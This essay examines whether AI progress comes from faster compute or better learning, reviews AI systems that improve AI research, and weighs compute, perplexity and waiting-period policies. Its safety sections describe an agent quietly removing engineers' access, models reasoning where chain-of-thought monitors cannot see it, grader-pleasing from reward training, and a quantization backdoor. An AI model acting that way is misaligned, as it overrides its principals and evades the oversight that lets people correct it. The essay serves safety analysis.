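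If gains depend on scale, a measure of algorithmic progress can keep rising even when nobody invents anything. Suppose the transformer's advantage over an LSTM doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, which is tenfold every 20 months. Comparing each year's best transformer with an LSTM would then show algorithmic efficiency doubling every 20 months, while comparing it with the original transformer would show no progress.

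This weakens one kind of evidence for an explosion on a fixed number of chips. The growth models estimate the rate of software improvement from years when compute was growing very fast. If much of that improvement came from using old ideas at larger scale, AI researchers with no additional chips might not be able to repeat it.

### How much came from better use of data?

Few researchers have estimated sample efficiency separately. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, offers unusually clear figures because participants record both the time and the amount of text they use. They try to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight chips. The original program, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes and used 10 billion tokens. By 2025 the record was about 3 minutes with 0.73 billion tokens.

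The time fell 15-fold and the number of tokens nearly 14-fold, so the time per token hardly changed. Participants wrote faster code, but other changes made each token require more computation, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On this small task, almost all of the net gain came from learning more per token. We can't assume the same of large models, because participants tuned their methods for one model size and one target.

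Compute efficiency can also rise while a laboratory uses more data. In 2022, DeepMind compared Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as much text. Chinchilla performed better with about the same amount of compute.

A method can also learn more from the same data by using more compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. They used larger models, stronger protection against memorising the text, and the combined predictions of several models. They estimated that the standard method would need about five times as much text to match the result. Because their method uses much more compute, it would look like a step backwards if progress were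 measured only by compute.

### What AI systems have improved so far

AI systems have started to make such improvements themselves. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models propose changes to a program. AlphaEvolve runs the changed versions and uses the ones that score best as starting points for further changes. It found a better way to divide the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini into pieces that suit Google's chips. The multiplications ran 23 percent faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent.

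The 23 percent and 1 percent figures are consistent if the component took up roughly a twentieth of the training time, since running 23 percent faster cuts its time by about 19 percent. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and it made one version of the attention code up to 32.5 percent faster. All of these are gains in speed. Gemini helped to speed up the training of Gemini, so the loop is real, but it is weak. In the compiler series, a first gain of 1 percent with proportional returns adds up to only about 1.01 percent.

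Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that real training runs have not become 52 times as fast.

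This test produces a speed-up, at least as far as the correctness checks can detect. But the difference between 3 and 52 reflects a change in what the models can find. Opus 4 on a faster chip would have made more attempts in the same time, but nothing in the test suggests that this would have closed the gap.

Karpathy's automated experiments of March 2026 mostly improved learning. A coding agent edited the program that trains a small language model, trained the model for five minutes and kept the edit if the error fell. In about two days it tried some 700 edits and found roughly 20 that helped. On a larger model, these reduced the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Several corrected things Karpathy had overlooked, such as a missing scaling factor in attention and poorly chosen optimiser settings. Because every trial lasted five minutes, an edit could also have succeeded by making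 the code faster, which would let the model train on more text.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that changes its own behaviour by rewriting its program. It tries each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of the versions that work, whereas the original Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was worthwhile. Its score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The new versions had better tools for viewing and editing files, and some made several attempts at a problem and picked the best.

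The agent's language model stayed the same, so the system improved how it used the model without changing what the model had learned. A faster chip would have made the original agent quicker, but the agent would still have failed the same problems. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the process was recursive by having the original agent make all the changes. The gains were smaller, which suggests that the improved versions were better at improving the agent than the original was. But the gains from changing only the program around a fixed model are probably limited.

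Agents have also attempted the NanoGPT speedrun. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), Bingchen Zhao and colleagues gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next. The agents struggled even with detailed hints about what the human record-holder had done. That result is out of date. *TasteVal* cites a July 2026 METR study that used the same speedrun as evidence that agents now approach expert researchers' cost-effectiveness on such tasks.

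One of Anthropic's experiments was designed to improve how models learn. Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's imperfect judgments. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

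### Choosing experiments

None of these examples shows how well AI systems would do at research in which choosing experiments matters more than writing code. *TasteVal* (2026) separates these skills. The model under test describes experiments and interprets their results, while a second AI model, the same in every run, writes the code and carries out the experiments. The eight tasks include choosing text for training a language model, and each attempt may use 40 hours on a single chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

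Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

Models are quickly learning to reach a good result with fewer experiments, but the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly. Measured against the experts' results, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

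Choosing better experiments is a change in behaviour, but the benchmark also tests the effect of extra reasoning alone. The researchers made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and list conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain.

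A faster chip would give the same model time for this extra thought, so the test is evidence on whether a fast researcher could replace experiments with thinking. The estimated gain equals about 1.4 months of the recent trend. Much faster thinking might help more, but this result is no reason to expect a large effect from speed alone.

To examine whether the models had new ideas, the researchers also had an AI model label 540 final submissions. It found none with an essential component that was missing from the published literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs contained none either. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the human experts also produced none in their 40 hours. Of the experts' submissions, 20 percent adjusted a known recipe, 72 percent combined known methods and 8 percent substantially changed a known method.

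The tasks are easier than real research in one important way, because every experiment gets a clear score within minutes. When the researchers withheld the scores on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. The experts had worked with the scores, so 0.54 probably understates the model's efficiency relative to people's. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

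### Reports from inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

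That last figure is surprising beside Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, because much of the work of running models for users is making them fast. But Anthropic's test involves a fixed program that is timed and checked for correctness, while an engineer at OpenAI has to change a large working system without breaking anything else. An AI system can therefore be excellent at speeding up code in a test and still fail at most of the speed work a laboratory needs.

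OpenAI's agents also play little part in deciding what to learn next. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company's researchers increasingly used agents at every stage of research between January and August 2026, but rarely for high-level planning. The Rundown AI notes that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but that available compute had also grown, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from agents. The agents' own compute costs up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

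Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also measures who leads the work, not how much faster the company learns. If Claude started leading a quarter of the projects and ran them at the same pace people had, its share would rise but progress would not speed up.

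There is some evidence about the quality of Claude's decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

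Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own progress and didn't find one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Yet AI's role in writing code had grown quickly. According to figures from the same report in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote over 75 percent of production code, and the share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. About 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

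In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, explains that the term here covers AI systems that contribute to their successors, a looser definition than one requiring each system to be better than the last at making improvements. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without making each one a larger advance.

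Both statements can be true. If ideas get harder to find, as the growth models assume, AI may now supply much of the extra research effort needed to keep progress steady. Faster coding may also have moved the delay to other parts of the work. Anthropic found that once its engineers were producing much more code, people couldn't review it fast enough. The October finding deserves more weight on whether progress has sped up, because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of what AI had contributed.

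### Incremental work and rare ideas

The gains AI systems have made so far lean towards speed and tuning, partly because these are the easiest to automate. A program can time a faster version of a piece of code in seconds, whereas a new architecture may show its value only after an expensive training run. People therefore point AI systems at problems where results can be scored quickly and reliably. The gains would probably lean this way even if the systems were equally good at both kinds of work.

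Anthropic argues that this limitation matters less than it seems, because ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude now does this work well. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and the new balance of text and model size account for most of the growth in efficiency, and that smaller improvements add little. If that pattern continues, AI systems that only do incremental work will miss the largest gains.

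The dispute is hard to settle from history because the large ideas and the incremental work depended on each other. The transformer was far more useful at the scale of 2023 than at the scale of 2017, and thousands of engineers spent those years making larger training runs possible. Their work included faster chips and faster code, so speed helped show how good the transformer was.

The most recent progress is also getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, make this point about the skills that AI research requires. But laboratories could collect much better evidence on whether gains are in speed or in learning with methods they already have. Whenever they change a training program, they could publish its time per operation, its operations per example and the number of examples it needs to reach a fixed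 score. They would have to repeat the measurements at several model sizes, since a gain in a small model may grow or disappear in a large one.

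## Which dangers come from speed, and which need better algorithms?

Suppose a company announces that its new AI system is last month's system running ten times faster. Customers would get the same answers sooner, but anyone responsible for safety would want to know whether the system has become more dangerous and whether last month's tests still apply.

### More work and less time to respond

A faster system makes mistakes at the same rate per task, but it makes more of them per day. Suppose an AI agent that tidies up files deletes something irreplaceable once in a million tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, this happens about once every three years, and at 100,000 tasks a day, about every ten days.

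People also have less time to step in. If an agent needs ten hours to break into a network and copy its files, and security staff notice after four, they can stop it. If the agent works ten times faster and never has to wait for the network, it finishes three hours before anyone notices. A person who approves 20 of an agent's actions an hour can spend three minutes on each, but at 200 an hour that falls to 18 seconds.

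Governments are even slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers what happens if AI simply speeds up research. Let A(t) be the level of AI capability at time t if people do all the research. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the level becomes A(10t), and each year brings a decade of progress. If capability had been doubling once a year, it would double about every five weeks and grow 1,024-fold in one year instead of ten. The curve keeps its shape, so exponential growth stays exponential and never reaches a singularity, but the speedup alone would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

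In this example only the research gets faster, but the systems it produces get better, so people encounter new behaviour ten times as often. A company that released a model every four months would put 40 months of progress into each release. Ord warns that such large jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. They would also widen the gap between the leading company and a rival a few months behind it, making it more likely that one company ends up far ahead of everyone else.

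These dangers matter mainly because parts of safety research can't speed up by the same factor. Suppose a safety project needs two years of thinking and programming, then a year of watching how people use a released model. Capability advances by three years' worth in that time. If research otherwise becomes ten times faster, the thinking and programming take about ten weeks but the watching still takes a year, so capability advances by 12 years' worth at today's pace before the project ends.

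In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gives one reason to slow down: work on preventing risks needs time to keep up. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for companies' plans to use AI in safety research (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

### New strategies, skills and goals

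Some dangers can't come from speed alone. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website running. The old version restarts the server whenever it fails, and its program contains no other remedy. A new version has learned that most failures follow changes by the company's engineers, so it quietly removes their access. The old version would not have done this even on a faster chip, and a tester who had watched it restart the server for a year would have had no warning that the new version would.

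A change in behaviour can also bring a skill that weakens a safeguard. Many companies look for dangerous plans by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which predict text better can also do more work without writing out their reasoning. Such a model could carry out part of a plan without writing anything that a monitor could detect. The evidence is a correlation across models that also differ in other ways, but such a skill could weaken monitoring even if nobody intended the model to have it. An exact speed-up doesn't change the written reasoning, although it gives monitors more to read each hour.

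Goals can shift when the learning process changes. In reinforcement learning, a new way of scoring mathematics answers can also strengthen a model's habit of guessing what the grader wants. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that companies use this stage of training both to teach models to write code and solve science problems and to make them helpful, honest and harmless. A change meant to improve coding may therefore make the model less honest. If engineers only make the training program run faster, it produces the same model with the same goals.

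Those goals may already be bad. Ord also warns that one misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system built after it. Speeding up a system wouldn't give it that aim, but if it already had the aim, it would get further before anyone looked.

### Which tests survive a speed-up

An exact speed-up doesn't change a program's output after any history, so any test that depends only on those outputs has the same result. A model that refused 999 of 1,000 dangerous requests before the speed-up will refuse the same 999 afterward. If the model makes random choices, it will refuse each request with the same probability as before.

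Faster hardware can change the result of a test with a deadline. In the UK AI Security Institute's trials, no model completed one simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. If testers had stopped each model after the time it took to write 10 million, they would have concluded that it couldn't complete the attack. On a chip three times as fast, the same model could write 30 million tokens in that time. Testers can avoid this error by limiting tokens instead of hours, and by setting the limit as high as a determined user could afford.

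A faster agent would still respond to the same history in the same way, but it may encounter different histories. A faster trading agent acts on prices that would have changed before the slower one responded, and its trades then affect the next prices. It also does more work in a day, so its histories may grow longer than any in the tests.

Many practical speed-ups are approximate, and these need fresh testing even when average scores stay the same. Suppose quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, changes one refusal in 200 into an answer. A model that previously answered 1 dangerous request in 1,000 would then answer about 6.

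Somebody could also exploit the difference on purpose. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Kazuki Egashira and colleagues trained a model that wrote mostly secure code at full precision but produced vulnerable code far more often after quantisation. A safety test of the full-precision model would miss this.

A company therefore needs a reason to believe that a speed-up leaves a program's behavior unchanged. For speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check, there is a proof that the method preserves the large model's output distribution. An AI system that rewrites its own code and reports that only the speed has changed may not provide such a proof, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Passing a set of correctness checks shows only that the old and new versions agree on those checks. Without a proof, the safe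 course is to rerun the safety tests.

### Limits on training compute

Most proposed policies to slow AI development are based on a quantity that a pure speed-up doesn't change. For example, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Moving the finished model to faster chips doesn't change that number, so the same rules apply.

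Switching to an equivalent algorithm can change whether the law's presumption applies to a model. Suppose training takes 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and engineers then find a way to produce the same model with half as many. The count falls to 7.5 × 10^24, so the presumption no longer applies, although the model gives exactly the same answers.

Compute thresholds also track changes in behaviour poorly. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training turn compute into capability at different rates, with reasoning training as its main example. The thresholds also leave out the compute that reasoning models use after training.

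### Limits on perplexity

At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but the limits would be only as strict as whoever judges the safeguards.

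The proposed yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives half the tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

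A faster chip changes none of these probabilities, so a model that is only faster has the same perplexity, and the limit would not stop a company from running it a thousand times faster. An equivalent training algorithm can get a model around a compute threshold, but not around this limit. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater compute efficiency.

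Perplexity also misses many changes in behaviour, because it describes a model before reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also barely differ in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart.

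Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

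Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He objected that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious drawback if goals are most likely to shift during that stage, because the limit doesn't measure it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so the model's perplexity is infinite however capable it is. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once if it was lifted. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favour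 the proposal, preferably with restrictions on the search for new methods. That seems right for a limit aimed at changes in behaviour, because the proposal covers one important source of those changes and, if draganover is correct, also delays models that can think without leaving a written record.

### Waiting periods and generation times

A waiting period restricts how companies may use a new model rather than how capable the model may be. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. As Lifland quotes the proposal, companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones.

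Making last month's model run ten times faster would probably not trigger the wait, since its answers would stay the same. Amodei also describes using AI to make calculations on chips more efficient as "mundane and unremarkable". During a 60-day wait, the company could therefore use the faster model to do work that would have taken 600 days at the old speed.

The wait limits how short the generation time can get, and generation time matters most in Ord's mathematics. With a 60-day wait, there can be at most about six generations of much stronger models a year, however fast each model runs. But the rule sets no minimum generation time for loops that make only small improvements, because each improvement may be too small to count as "significantly greater".

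Simulations suggest that the wait would delay advanced AI by months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, even if the rule applied to every small improvement. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement only weakly supports either one.

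Gould and Bostock quote Amodei, who described the wait as a "control rod", the device that slows a nuclear reaction. Yudkowsky had used the same comparison to make the opposite point, that an intelligent system may find a way round whatever is slowing it down. One simple way round the wait is to switch the research to last month's model, and people would do it without any help from the AI.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), so it too would probably exempt a model that is only faster. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. If a takeoff needed six more generations of models, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

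The AI Futures Project would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. This limits how much research AIs can do, whether a company runs many slow copies or a few fast ones. A more efficient algorithm that produces the same outputs would still get more work out of the permitted compute.

Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This is the only policy here that measures calendar time directly, so it would detect a pure speed-up that shortened the loop. If successive generations took 120, 90 and 68 days, regulators could see the acceleration even if nobody agreed on how to measure intelligence. The reports would not reveal a new learning method that made each generation far better in the same number of days, or a fast system that did other work,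 such as breaking into networks. A laboratory that updates its models every week would also need a rule for when one generation ends and the next begins.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would outlaw superintelligent AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do and does not define self-improvement. A system falls under the ban if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, if "easily" made modifications would let it do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

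A speed-up changes the result of the first test only for a system that can match people but needs more time than they do. That system would pass on a fast enough chip. Since moving a program to a faster chip is an easy modification, the ban might already cover the system while it runs on the slow chip. The disempowerment test is more sensitive to speed, because seizing power depends on acting before others can respond.

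Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. In November Casar also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Whoever drafts that ban would have to decide whether a faster system counts as an improved one. If it does, the ban would cover Google's use of Gemini to cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Otherwise, a company could legally use AI to make its AI researchers faster without limit.

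| Policy | Same model on a faster chip | Same model from a cheaper training algorithm | More capable model from a new training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for training compute | no effect | may free the model from the rules | applies only if training used enough operations |
| Limit on perplexity | no effect | no effect | applies if the model predicts text better |
| Waiting period | probably no effect | probably no effect | applies if the model is much more capable |
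| Reports of generation time | show it if the loop gets shorter | show it if the loop gets shorter | show it only if the loop's length changes |
| Ban on superintelligence | may apply if deadlines count | no effect | applies at human level |

### Slowing a fast system down

Arguably, this sorting matters little, because a fast enough human-level system is already dangerous. Vinge's prisoner, whose captors think a million times more slowly, doesn't need a new kind of intelligence to escape. Ten thousand competent hackers working at ten times human speed could do enormous damage with methods security experts already know. If they turned to AI research, they might soon produce better algorithms too. This is a good reason to restrict very fast systems without waiting for proof that they are cleverer than people.

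But the kind of improvement still determines which restrictions can work. A company can undo an exact speed-up by running the system more slowly, and its earlier test results then apply again. It can also hire more reviewers, because the old system might have taken any of the same actions, and people already know how to judge them. If a new algorithm has found strategies that nobody understands, slowing it down doesn't remove them, and additional reviewers may all miss the same thing. The company then needs new tests, or a way to examine how the system reaches its decisions.

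Slowing a system down also gives up the benefits of speed, so competition makes it hard to sustain. It's easy to do badly, too. Suppose the company lets the fast agent act only once a minute, as the old one did, but leaves its chips running at full speed. The agent can now do ten times as much thinking before each action, like Hutter's doctor with ten hours for every test result. If it uses that time, it may choose different actions, and the company is then running a system it hasn't tested. To get the old agent back, the company has to limit how much the agent computes between actions as well as how often it acts.
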